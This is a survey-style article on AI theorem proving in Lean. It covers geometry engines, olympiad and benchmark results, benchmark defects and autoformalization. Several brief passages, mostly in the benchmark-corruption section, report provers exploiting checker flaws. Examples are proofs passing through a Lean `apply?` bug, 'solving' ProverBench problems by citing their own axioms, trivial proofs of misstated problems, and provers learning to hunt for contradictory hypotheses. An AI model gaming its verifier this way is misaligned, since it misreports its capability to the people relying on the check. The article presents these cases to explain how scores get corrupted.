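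### Do the gains last?

The gains from each source tend to shrink. Xin, Guo and colleagues repeated their loop until another round brought only marginal improvement, and Polu and colleagues also saw gains level off with a fixed set of statements. Self-play delays this, but it still starts from existing statements to produce new ones.

Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the benchmark. Leang and colleagues applied their five mutations to the miniF2F test problems, and every prover they tested scored lower on the mutated set, including their own, which had trained on mutations of that kind. Part of the drop could come from added difficulty, since a generalized problem can be harder than the original. Even so, a higher miniF2F score may not reflect an equal rise in ability.

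Unfaithful formal statements harm a translator more than a prover. A prover can still learn from proving or refuting a mistranslation. Statements with contradictory hypotheses are worse, because a prover rewarded for exploiting them learns to look for contradictions instead of doing mathematics. A translator learns from pairs of English and Lean statements, so a wrong pair teaches it a wrong translation, whether or not the Lean is provable. Most of the evidence concerns how many statements are wrong. Experiments that vary the share of wrong statements and measure the effect on the trained model would be more informative.

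### The machine-written Lean of 2026

By line count, the shortage of formal mathematics ended in 2026. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times the size of Mathlib (DAPLab, 2026). In November the start-up Axiom announced that its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, in some 16 million lines (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, released the same month, has roughly 17 million lines (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Together the three are about twenty times the size of Mathlib.

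Much of that is poor material for a library. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof and about 533,000 supporting lemmas local to single files. Together that is two to two and a half times the number of theorems in Mathlib, depending on which count of Mathlib is used. Anthropic says that about 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate and that the code is not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib. Avigad and colleagues, seven Lean experts, think the code probably has "little ongoing value". They also describe machine-written code for a sphere-packing theorem that the project's human team tried to clean up, then threw away because starting again was easier.

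Poor library code can still be good training data, because a prover doesn't need elegant lemmas. Leang and colleagues found that 12% of the proofs in a sample of their data were faulty, yet their model still improved. The Fermat code contains long, accepted arguments in fields where Mathlib has little. But it is largely one model's output on one theorem, so another model of the same kind may learn little that is new from it, and hundreds of thousands of its local lemmas make sense only inside the file that uses them.

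The pairing problem also affects training data for translators. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that all the code did, but anyone who scraped the papers and code as matching pairs would collect some mislabelled examples.

Well-chosen statements with trustworthy definitions remain scarce, and some projects now write only statements, without proofs. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) lists Formal Conjectures, which states open problems in Lean, and the Annals Challenge, which states theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*. AI systems write the Tau Ceti library, but people choose what to formalize and maintain its roadmaps. AI reviewers check each contribution using rubrics that cover misformalized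 and vacuous statements. The project says machine-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, but expects confidence in them to grow as more theorems build on them.

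## Why do geometry and some other fields have provers of their own?

Formal training data was scarcest in olympiad geometry, because many of its problems were hard to state in Lean. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, Mathlib still had gaps in its geometry, including incircles and congruence, that made many problems impractical to state. Google DeepMind therefore gave the geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad to a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, which doesn't use Lean.

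Volunteers can add missing definitions, but a geometry problem also leaves much of its meaning to the diagram. Shen, Guo and colleagues point out in *MechGeo* (2026) that "D lies on BC" can mean that D is anywhere on the line, on the segment, or strictly between B and C. Each reading gives a different statement that Lean accepts. One Lean version of a 2007 olympiad problem about a parallelogram allowed all four corners to lie on one line, and in that case the claim was false.

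A small language made only for such problems avoids much of this. AlphaGeometry, the prover described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu et al., 2024), uses one with nine basic kinds of statement, for instance that three points lie on a line or that two angles are equal. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh et al., 2025) gives the example of proving that a triangle with AB = AC has equal base angles. The goal is written `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

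In this language, each problem is written as an ordered list of points, each defined as the intersection of at most two lines or circles, so a program can draw the diagram and check facts numerically. But the language can't express inequalities or moving points, and it covers only 66% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2000 to 2024.

### An engine that deduces and a model that adds points

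AlphaGeometry's deduction engine has two parts. One is a deductive database, which holds the known facts and a fixed list of rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". It applies each rule wherever the rule fits, adds the resulting facts, and repeats until no new facts appear.

Such rules handle angle chasing badly, because a solver may need to add and subtract any number of angles. The engine's other part, algebraic reasoning, turns facts into linear equations. It gives each line a direction, so that an angle is the difference between two directions. Equal ratios become equal differences of logarithms. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, then finds the consequences. For example, if four lengths satisfy a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then a + c equals both 2b and 2d, so b = d. The two parts alternate until neither finds a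 new fact, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Neither part can add a point to the diagram. In the example with AB = AC, Trinh and colleagues' engine runs out of deductions before it reaches the goal. The language model then proposes a point, and the engine starts again:

| Step | Comes from | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The problem | AB = AC |
| 2 | Language model | D is the midpoint of BC |
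| 3 | Engine | BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line |
| 4 | Engine | Triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, so ∠ABD = ∠ACD |
| 5 | Engine | D lies on BC, so ∠ABC = ∠ACB |

Point D has the same role as the witness `w1 + w2` in `even_plus_even`. Choosing it is the one step that requires insight, and there are infinitely many candidates.

### Theorems from random diagrams

The model needed proofs that contain added points to learn which points help, but hardly any had been formalized. Trinh and colleagues generated them from random diagrams. The engine deduced everything it could from each diagram. For each deduced fact, a traceback procedure then found the earlier facts and construction steps needed to prove it.

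For example, in a triangle ABC, the altitudes from B and C have feet D and E and meet at H. The engine proves that AH is perpendicular to BC. The statement of this theorem needs only A, B, C and H, but the proof also uses D and E. The program therefore moves the construction of D and E from the problem into the proof, and the model learns to supply them when given only the problem.

After three days on 100,000 processors, the team had 100 million distinct theorems, nine million of them with at least one added point. They trained a 151-million-parameter model on all of these, and then again on the nine million. At test time the model generates 32 constructions for each partial solution, the engine tries them, and the search keeps the 512 sequences to which the model assigns the highest probability.

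AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO problems that fit its language. The engine alone solved 14, and 15 when GPT-4 suggested the points.

AlphaGeometry 2 has a larger language, which covers 88% of the IMO problems, and an engine more than 300 times as fast. The engine can also prove that two differently named points are the same. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a circle. The model can add a point X′ where a crosses the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X′ must be X. Several Gemini-based language models search in parallel and share the facts that the engine proves.

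The IMO set 45 geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which Chervonyi and colleagues count as 50 because they split some in two. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50, and its language can't express six of the other eight. Its new engine alone solved 16, and the first AlphaGeometry solved 27. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry, which handled geometry for *Seed-Prover*, solved 43. It also solved 22 of 39 hard problems that the IMO had shortlisted. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 19 of those but had not attempted all of them.

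### How much does the neural network add?

A much older approach needs no added points. It places B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The hypothesis AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², or 2x − 1 = 0. The tangents of the two base angles are y/x and y/(1 − x), so the angles are equal if y(1 − x) − yx = 0. The left side is −y(2x − 1), a multiple of the hypothesis polynomial 2x − 1, so it is zero.

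Wu's method, which Wen-Tsün Wu published in the 1970s, proves geometry theorems by writing the hypotheses and the conclusion as polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points. It rearranges the hypotheses so that each equation introduces one new coordinate, then divides the conclusion by them in turn. A remainder of zero proves the theorem, provided that certain expressions, which the method lists, are not zero. The proofs are long calculations that people can't easily follow, and the polynomials can become too large for the computer's memory.

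Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. When Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues retested it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), it solved 15, although their software could not express four of the 30. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. AlphaGeometry had missed two of the 15.

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) then showed that a program can choose useful points without a neural network. Its system, HAGeo, calculates where candidate points would fall and gives priority to those that land on an additional line or circle, such as a midpoint that also lies on a circle already in the diagram. HAGeo solved 28 problems, while choosing points at random solved 25, the same number as AlphaGeometry.

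| Method | Solved of 30 | Neural network | Computing, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | No | Seconds to minutes |
| Engine with points from hand-written templates | 18 | No | 250 processes for 1.5 hours |
| Wu's method | 15 | No | Laptop, 5 minutes per problem |
| Wu's method or the engine | 21 | No | Laptop, 5 minutes per problem |
| Random points, faster engine | 25 | No | 64 cores, 1.5 hours |
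| HAGeo | 28 | No | 64 cores, 1.5 hours |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Yes | 4 GPUs and 10,000 processes, shared by all problems |
| AlphaGeometry or Wu's method | 27 | Yes | Both of the above |

On these 30 problems, the language model did no better than a fast engine that tried thousands of random points. Trinh and colleagues' comparison made the model look more necessary than it was, partly because their engine was slow. Duan and colleagues' engine was about 20 times as fast, so it could test many more constructions.

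The benchmark is also fairly easy, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems with difficulty ratings. HAGeo solved 263 of them with 2,048 attempts per problem, adding random points solved 204, and AlphaGeometry solved 177. AlphaGeometry's result understates what it can do, because its search kept only 16 sequences at a time instead of 512. HAGeo solved only two of the 22 hardest problems, even with 8,192 attempts.

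The strongest evidence for the neural part is AlphaGeometry 2's rise from 16 to 42 on the larger set, but Duan and colleagues did not report a score on that set, so we don't know how well heuristics alone would do on it. What the model learns may be fairly simple. Seed-Geometry's model isn't given the goal when it proposes points, which suggests that much depends on the diagram alone. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a system that solved 22 of the 30 problems after training on only 100,000 synthetic ones, a thousandth as many as AlphaGeometry used, although it started from a larger model that already had some mathematical ability.

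### Inequalities

Trinh and colleagues write that applying their method to another field requires formal definitions, a way to sample random premises, a symbolic engine, and a traceback procedure for that engine. Few fields have all four, and Ju and Dong warn that such systems may not transfer to other fields without substantial changes.

Inequalities come close. Trinh and colleagues' example is a 1964 IMO problem, which asks for a proof that the sides a, b and c of any triangle satisfy

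a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

One proof introduces positive numbers x, y and z with a = y + z, b = z + x and c = x + y. The inequality then simplifies to

x²y + x²z + y²x + y²z + z²x + z²y ≥ 6xyz

This follows from the rule that the average of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, applied to the six terms on the left. The substitution serves the same purpose as an added point in geometry.

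AIPS, a 2024 system by Wei, Sun and Wang, generates its own inequalities for training, much as AlphaGeometry generates theorems. It learns to judge which intermediate goals are promising, and it solved 10 of 20 olympiad-level problems. LIPS, from 2025, divides the work between symbolic tools and a language model. The symbolic tools handle scaling, which means replacing an expression with a simpler bound using a known inequality, such as the one about averages. A program can list the possible scaling steps because there are a limited number of known inequalities and ways to match them to a goal. The language model handles rewriting, which includes steps like the substitution above and has endless options. A bound that is too generous can turn a true goal into a false one, so the symbolic tools also discard goals they find to be false.

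### What these proofs rest on, and whether Lean has caught up

AlphaGeometry has no small kernel that checks its proofs independently. A reader has to trust the list of rules, the code that applies them, and the numerical checks on the diagram. Duan and colleagues found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 IMO problem, where one step assumed without justification that three points lay on a line. They therefore count 24 solved problems for AlphaGeometry, not 25. A coach of the US olympiad team had graded AlphaGeometry's solutions, but only those for 2000 and 2015.

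A subtler risk is that the engine uses a single drawn diagram to check facts such as whether two points are distinct or a triangle's vertices run clockwise, and these facts may not hold in another diagram that fits the same problem. AlphaGeometry 2 writes these checks into its proofs as explicit steps, so a reader can at least see them. The translation can also lose part of the question. AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 problem shows that a point lies on the line BC, but the original problem also requires the point to lie between B and C.

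Shen and colleagues' MechGeo brings geometry back into Lean by combining both older approaches. A language model plans the proof in geometric terms and converts selected steps into polynomials. An outside algebra program then looks for multipliers like the −y in the isosceles example, and Lean checks the multiplication, so nobody has to trust the outside program. Planning first keeps the algebra small. For one 2008 IMO problem, this replaced a system of 16 equations in 22 variables with six main systems of ten variables each.

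With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and two hours per problem, MechGeo proved 73 of 231 geometry statements, Numina-Lean-Agent 44, and Hilbert 13. MechGeo proved 29 without the outside algebra program, and 19 without either that program or its library for converting geometry into polynomials. The model mattered at least as much as the tools, since MechGeo proved 175 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen and colleagues did not run the other agents with the stronger model, so a general agent may come closer to MechGeo than these figures suggest.

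MechGeo has now proved 44 IMO geometry problems in Lean, 43 from earlier years and one from 2026. AlphaGeometry 2 and Seed-Geometry each solved about as many, though the lists differ. For 14 of the 43, the first machine-written statement was false. MechGeo found a counterexample to each, experts corrected the statements, and MechGeo then proved all 14. On Lean-IMO-Bench, where LEAP had scored 70%, MechGeo proved 12 of the 14 geometry statements and refuted the other two. Shen and colleagues say no system had proved any of the 12 before. If they are right, geometry accounted for 14 of the 18 problems that LEAP missed.

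The specialized engines are still much faster. Seed-Geometry solved the 2025 IMO geometry problem in two seconds after a person had translated the problem into the engine's language. Yuclid, the open-source engine in *Aristotle*, solves 17 of the 30 benchmark problems in about 0.4 seconds on one processor core without adding any points to the diagram. MechGeo needed more than two hours for one of its proofs.

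## What do olympiad medals and benchmark scores show?

Geometry is one of four subjects at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest the press mostly uses to judge mathematical AI. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each. AI systems have entered under different conditions each year, so their scores aren't directly comparable from year to year.

### The olympiad, year by year

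In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems and earned 28 of 42 points. Jiang and colleagues point out that experts first translated the problems into the systems' formal languages. Two former gold medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, scored the solutions for Google DeepMind.

At the 2025 IMO, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points with language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in English. Both missed the sixth problem, in combinatorics. IMO coordinators certified Google's score, while OpenAI took part unofficially and had former medallists grade its answers. Willison, a programmer who collected the companies' statements on his blog, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company declined the olympiad's invitation to a Lean version of the contest. Other entrants answered in Lean. Harmonic, the start-up behind Aristotle,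 posted formal proofs of five problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover also proved five. The formal systems did no better than the informal ones, but people only had to get the formal problem statements right and did not have to grade the proofs.

Seven of the 666 contestants at the 2026 olympiad, held in Shanghai in July, earned full marks. Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) said that their AI systems did too. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems after the human exam and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu says that the rules prohibited human help and that the organisers graded its answers. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen,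 2026) credits Xiaohongshu with the first perfect score by an AI, though Huawei also claims a perfect score.

The investor Deedy Das reported 42 points for four more systems. He ran the test himself, and Claude-based agents graded the answers, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report. His result is weaker evidence because a model that grades prose can miss the same gaps as the model that wrote it.

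Lean proofs of all six problems followed. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes HOA, in which one agent works on a proof and another reviews it until every check passes. HOA proved all six problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, and again with the open-weight model Kimi K3, starting from Lean statements that the company Axiom Math had prepared.

In *Magenta*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the English problems, so their system also had to write the formal statements. They believe that their seven-billion-parameter reasoning model is the smallest yet to solve all six. But the system also relied heavily on other models, including a translator with 32 billion parameters. The reasoning model needed an average of 5.7 rounds of correction per problem. With 8 to 16 independent attempts at each problem and no feedback from Lean, the system proved only one of the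 six. Its written solutions also didn't always match its formal proofs. Lean can't detect these mismatches, though an olympiad judge would deduct marks for them.

| Year | System | Result | Language | Time | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points | Lean and a geometry language, after human translation | Minutes to three days per problem | Two mathematicians |
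| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini | 35 of 42 | English | Contest time | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 of 42 | English | Contest time | Former medallists |
| 2025 | Aristotle | 5 of 6 problems | Lean, after human translation of the statements | Posted after the contest | Lean |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia, Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 each | Presumably prose | A deadline after the human exam | IMO organisers, according to the press reports |
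| 2026 | HOA | 6 of 6 | Lean, from Axiom's statements | Published in October | Lean |
| 2026 | Magenta | 6 of 6 | Lean, from its own statements | Published in September | Lean, plus a model that compared statement and problem |

Shen and colleagues proved the 2026 olympiad's geometry problem in about 82 minutes with MechGeo. The original problem places certain points strictly inside a triangle, while their Lean statement also allows them on the edge. This makes the theorem harder to prove, and its proof also settles the original problem.

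### Contests and benchmarks that provers have exhausted

Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a post on the Lean community's forum, reports that Axiom's prover had solved eight of the twelve problems from the December 2025 Putnam competition in Lean when the contest ended, and solved the other four in the following days. In its commentary on the results, Axiom argues that a separate geometry engine is no longer necessary, citing a problem about the centre of a circle through a triangle's corners. LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all twelve problems, so this contest no longer separates the leading provers.

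Scores on the standard benchmarks have also risen. On miniF2F, the best provers solved 29.2% of the test problems in 2021, 41.0% in 2022, 65.9% in late 2024 and 88.9% in spring 2025. Leang and colleagues now cite a best score of 99.2%, or about 242 of the 244 problems.

PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems up to 2023, lasted only a little longer. The Hilbert system solved 70.0% of it in 2025. Zhang and colleagues list these results on its 672 Lean problems, all of them the developers' own figures:

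| System | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 86.5% |
| Goedel-Architect | 642 | 95.5% |
| Mistral Prover | 658 | 97.9% |
| Aleph Prover | 668 | 99.4% |
| Harmonic | 672 | 100% |
| HOA | 672 | 100% |

A perfect score can't be used to rank the systems that reach it, but it shows that all 672 statements in the benchmark are provable, so none is false. Some could still be weaker than the Putnam questions they came from.

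### The harder tests

Newer benchmarks test university mathematics. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 problems from textbooks and graduate qualifying exams, which experienced Lean users formalized. The set is private so that models can't train on it. A model can search Mathlib and run Lean code, and has 40 turns to submit a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 33.5%, at an average of $1.34 and 67 minutes per problem, and Gemini 3 Pro came second with 18.5%. Models that ran code early and often tended to do better, while weaker ones often searched repeatedly for lemmas that don't exist. These models date from late 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

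*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers optimization and numerical computation, which miniF2F and PutnamBench largely omit. Its 1,000 Lean theorems come from 778 textbook exercises. Many exercises rely on definitions from earlier in the chapter, so the pipeline had to find and add them. A prover gets credit for an exercise only if it proves every theorem in the file.

With 32 attempts per exercise and no feedback from Lean, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 19.67%. GPT-5.4 solved 11.70% that way and 44.00% when it could work as an agent, reading Lean's errors and revising. Long and colleagues then gave two dedicated proving systems eight hours per exercise on a random sample of 200. M2F solved 71.5% of the sample and Aristotle 62.5%.

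Zhang and colleagues also report that HOA solved 251 of the 304 research-level theorems on the Lean-Eval leaderboard, and that GPT-5.6 alone solved 112.

| Benchmark | Best score | System | Budget or setting per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalProofBench | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 40 turns |
| CAM-Bench, all exercises | 44.0% | GPT-5.4 as an agent | About 2 million tokens |
| CAM-Bench, sample of 200 | 71.5% | M2F | 8 hours |
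| Lean-Eval | 82.6% | HOA | Repeated agent sessions with review |

Other benchmarks take their tasks from work in progress. RLMEval uses theorems from research-level Lean projects, and Long and colleagues cite it as evidence that success on curated benchmarks doesn't necessarily carry over to such projects. SorryDB, which Ravi and colleagues mention, indexes each `sorry` in public Lean repositories, so its tasks are ones that somebody needed done. New tasks keep appearing, which limits leaks. But because the set changes as projects change, scores from different months aren't directly comparable, and some gaps may be impossible to fill because the project's own statement is still wrong.

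Percentage scores are hard to interpret on Formal Conjectures, the collection of open problems stated in Lean. Nobody knows how many of its problems are within reach, so a prover that solves 2% of them might have done very well. Results on open problems are instead reported as counts, such as the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved.

A statement that nobody has proved is also hard to check for mistakes. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a set of 200 research problems that borrows support code from Formal Conjectures. Its developers used automated tactics to try to prove or refute each statement, since an easy success would suggest an error, but the tactics did neither for any statement. For 50 problems that already have solutions, the developers also proved the Lean statement, using public Lean proofs or recomputed certificates.

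### What corrupts a score

Wrong statements are the most studied problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports automatic checks on about 10,300 statements from 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench). The checks raised 4,833 flags and certified a defect for 398 of them, for instance by finding numbers that make the theorem false.

Neither figure is an error rate, because most flags are only warnings and the same problem can appear in several versions. Half of the certified defects (199) come from ProverBench, whose problems use Lean's `axiom` keyword, so a prover could "solve" one by citing the problem's own statement.

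Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0, so a formula can look right and mean something else. Contradictory hypotheses do more harm because they make any conclusion provable. An early version of one CombiBench problem defined N as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. In Lean, 0 is a period of every sequence, so no N could satisfy the condition.

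Some defects lower scores and others raise them. The auditors corrected 20 defective problems by hand. Of two provers that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. On ProofNet, whose flawed statements were often too weak, correction lowered the scores of the provers the auditors tested. Both kinds of error can occur in one benchmark and partly cancel, so a plausible total doesn't show that the statements are sound.

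Human reviewers make mistakes too. The audit's example of a missing hypothesis is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version doesn't say that the space is finite-dimensional. The auditors call this condition essential, but the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. Reviewers also miss real errors. Nobody noticed that the formal statement of Erdős problem 124 was weaker than what Erdős meant until Aristotle "solved" it with a trivial proof.

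A statement can also be faithful and still allow an empty answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, give the example "find all real x such that x² = 4". A prover allowed to fill in the answer itself can write "the set of all x with x² = 4", and Lean will accept it.

The risk grows when the system writes the formal statement itself. Leang and colleagues tested Magenta on 30 problems from the AIME, an American school contest. With the model that compares its Lean statements with the original problems switched off, Magenta returned 11 answers with accepted proofs, and five were wrong. With that model switched on, it returned 19, all correct.

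*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, lets an agent report such faults by submitting a machine-checked proof that a task is defective, for example that no program could meet its specification. The failure then counts against the benchmark, not the agent.

The checking procedure can also fail. The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that relied on a Lean bug used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a suitable lemma. In Lean versions before 4.20, a proof using this tactic could appear to succeed, without the usual warning about `sorry`, although the theorem had never passed the kernel's normal check. HOA checks its finished proofs with comparator, and Magenta uses a similar tool called SafeVerify.

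PutnamBench problems have published solutions, and a large model has probably read many of them. A high score may therefore show only that the model can turn a remembered argument into Lean, which is useful but different from finding the argument. Leang and colleagues tested for this by rewording the AIME problems. Magenta's small reasoning model, working alone, solved 24 of the 30 originals and 21 of the reworded ones. The difference is only three problems, and they concede that changing the numbers would have been a stronger test. HOA has a milder form of this problem because it saves lemmas from solved problems for later ones, which makes its test easier than that of a system that starts every problem from nothing.

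At least five versions of miniF2F are in wide use, and papers often don't say which one they used. The audit certified 13 defects in an early Lean 4 version with 488 statements, and none in two others. That difference is larger than the gap between 99.2% and a perfect score. Library updates also change the difficulty. An early version of one ProofNet exercise defined "perfect set" itself because Mathlib had no definition. A later version uses Mathlib's definition, which comes with lemmas already proved about it.

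On CAM-Bench, GPT-5.4 used about 2 million tokens per exercise as an agent, while the models without feedback used between 260,000 and 700,000. The agent had both feedback and more tokens, so the test can't show how much each contributed to its score.

Comparisons of how much computation provers use depend on what is counted. Leang and colleagues compared two provers inside Magenta, the open-weight Leanstral and OpenAI's Codex, and both eventually proved every AIME problem. Leanstral needed about 60,000 tokens from the reasoning model, and Codex needed about 900,000. But Leanstral also makes up to 3,000 internal calls on a problem, and when these are counted, Codex appears to use less computation. Codex's internal computation isn't visible, so it is unknown which prover uses less overall.

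### What a score predicts about research use

A high score on a benchmark with fixed statements is good evidence that a system can prove correctly stated lemmas in fields the library covers. Mathematicians need many such lemmas. Kung and colleagues, for example, used LEAP to formalize a proof of a subproblem of a question Donald Knuth posed about graphs.

These results are less predictive for tasks that are longer or need mathematics outside the library. Long and colleagues examined the exercises that M2F and Aristotle had failed, and found that more than two thirds of the failures involved losing track of a long proof and about half involved missing or misused library facts. Both problems are more common in research formalization than in textbook exercises.

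A model's skill in ordinary mathematics, even when it has won an olympiad medal in English, is a poor guide to how well it writes Lean proofs without feedback. On CAM-Bench, the models got between 70% and 84% of the exercises right in prose on the first attempt, but none proved even 20% in Lean with 32 attempts per exercise.

Jiang and colleagues argue that benchmark accuracy, accepted contributions to a repository, finished formalization projects and claims about open problems are different achievements, not steps on one scale. A benchmark supplies the statement to prove, but in a formalization project somebody has to choose definitions that hundreds of later lemmas can use, and no score in this section measures that choice. For a claim about an open problem, the result must also be new. First Proof, an evaluation on research problems, grades attribution and exposition separately from correctness.

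Low scores can also mislead, by understating what AI can do. At the end of 2025, the best model on FormalProofBench failed two thirds of its exam and textbook problems. Nine months later, Anthropic announced the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Newer models explain part of the difference, but so does a larger budget. FormalProofBench allowed 40 turns per problem, while the Fermat proof took 11 days. A score from a short test is closer to a lower limit on what a well-funded project can do than to a forecast.

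## How is ordinary mathematics translated into formal statements, and how is the meaning checked?

Benchmarks include formal statements, but most mathematics exists only in prose, so a person or a program must write a Lean version before a prover can start. Lean can't check whether this version is faithful, meaning that it has the same meaning as its source.

Take the claim that if two positive real numbers add up to 1, their reciprocals add up to at least 4. It holds because 1/a + 1/b = (a + b)/(ab) = 1/(ab), and ab is at most 1/4. Lean accepts all four of these statements, but only `correct` is faithful:

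```lean
theorem correct (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (h : a + b = 1) : 1 / a + 1 / b ≥ 4 := by sorry

theorem b_unrestricted (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a)
    (h : a + b = 1) : 1 / a + 1 / b ≥ 4 := by sorry

theorem zero_allowed (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b)
    (h : a + b = 1) : 1 / a + 1 / b ≥ 4 := by sorry

theorem whole_numbers (a b : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (h : a + b = 1) : 1 / a + 1 / b ≥ 4 := by sorry
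```

The statement `b_unrestricted` lacks the hypothesis that b is positive. It is false because a = 2 and b = −1 add up to 1, but their reciprocals add up to −1/2.

`zero_allowed` only requires the numbers to be non-negative. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy every hypothesis, and the sum is 1. On paper the same condition would do no harm, because writing 1/a already rules out a = 0.

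In `whole_numbers`, a and b have the wrong type. No two positive whole numbers add up to 1, so the hypotheses contradict each other and the theorem is vacuous. The same short proof would work with 4,000 in place of 4. This is the most dangerous of the three mistakes because the proof is accepted, whereas a prover can refute the other two statements.

### From a few examples to whole theories

Early language-model translators learned the task only from examples in the prompt, an approach known as few-shot translation. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Yuhuai Wu and colleagues showed a model a few English statements with their Isabelle versions and then gave it a new statement to translate. The model translated 25.3% of the competition problems perfectly.

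A model can interpret a problem correctly and still fail to translate it because it gets the library's name for a concept wrong. ProofNet, a set of 371 exercises published in 2023, came with a method that searches Mathlib for statements similar to the one being translated and adds them to the prompt, so the model can copy their names and conventions.

The ProofNet team also trained a translator on back-translated pairs. Mathlib has many formal statements but few matching English sentences. Translating Lean into English is easier than the reverse, since English doesn't have to compile. A strong model therefore writes an English version of each library statement, and a smaller model learns to translate the English back into Lean. Xin, Guo and colleagues built their first training pairs this way, and Herald, a translator that Jiang and colleagues describe, also learned from English annotations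 of Mathlib. Such pairs cover only mathematics already in Mathlib, and their English is probably closer to the Lean than a textbook sentence would be.

Translators can also retry after compiler errors, as FMC's pipeline does. Retrying corrects invented names and mismatched types, but it also encourages any change that makes the statement compile, even one that alters its meaning.

Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, measured how far compiling and faithfulness can diverge. Their benchmark contains 52,052 definitions, theorems, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. These are some of the results for statements:

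| Translator | Compiles | Faithful, among those that compile | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina 7B | 27.3% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Goedel 8B | 20.3% | 34.9% | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, best prompt | 21.7% | 35.9% | 7.8% |
| ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 9.8% |

Kimina's translations compiled most often but were the least faithful. ReForm, which was trained to review its own translations while writing them, did best overall. On definitions, the highest score came from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored 6.6% without examples in the prompt, 13.8% with a few examples, and 16.7% with better instructions and examples.

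These figures are rough. The paper's introduction gives best scores of 10.5% and 20.3% instead of 9.8% and 16.7%, and ReForm's first two percentages multiply to 9.2%, not 9.8%. A model judged faithfulness, and in a separate test it judged only 75% of statements and 80% of definitions correctly. Kimina's 8.4% could therefore be mostly judging errors.

Definitions matter because concepts in graduate mathematics depend on earlier ones. To state a proposition about Dedekind rings, a translator needs formal definitions of Dedekind rings, prime ideals and principal ideal rings, and of the concepts those definitions use. Patel and colleagues recorded these dependencies and found that the longest chain below an entry averages 30 steps. The average is about 50 steps in textbooks on Lie algebras or quantum groups and about six in set theory and logic. The best model correctly translated 2.6% of the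 roughly 700 entries with the longest chains. Translations were correct for 27.9% of definitions already in Mathlib and 16.8% of other definitions.

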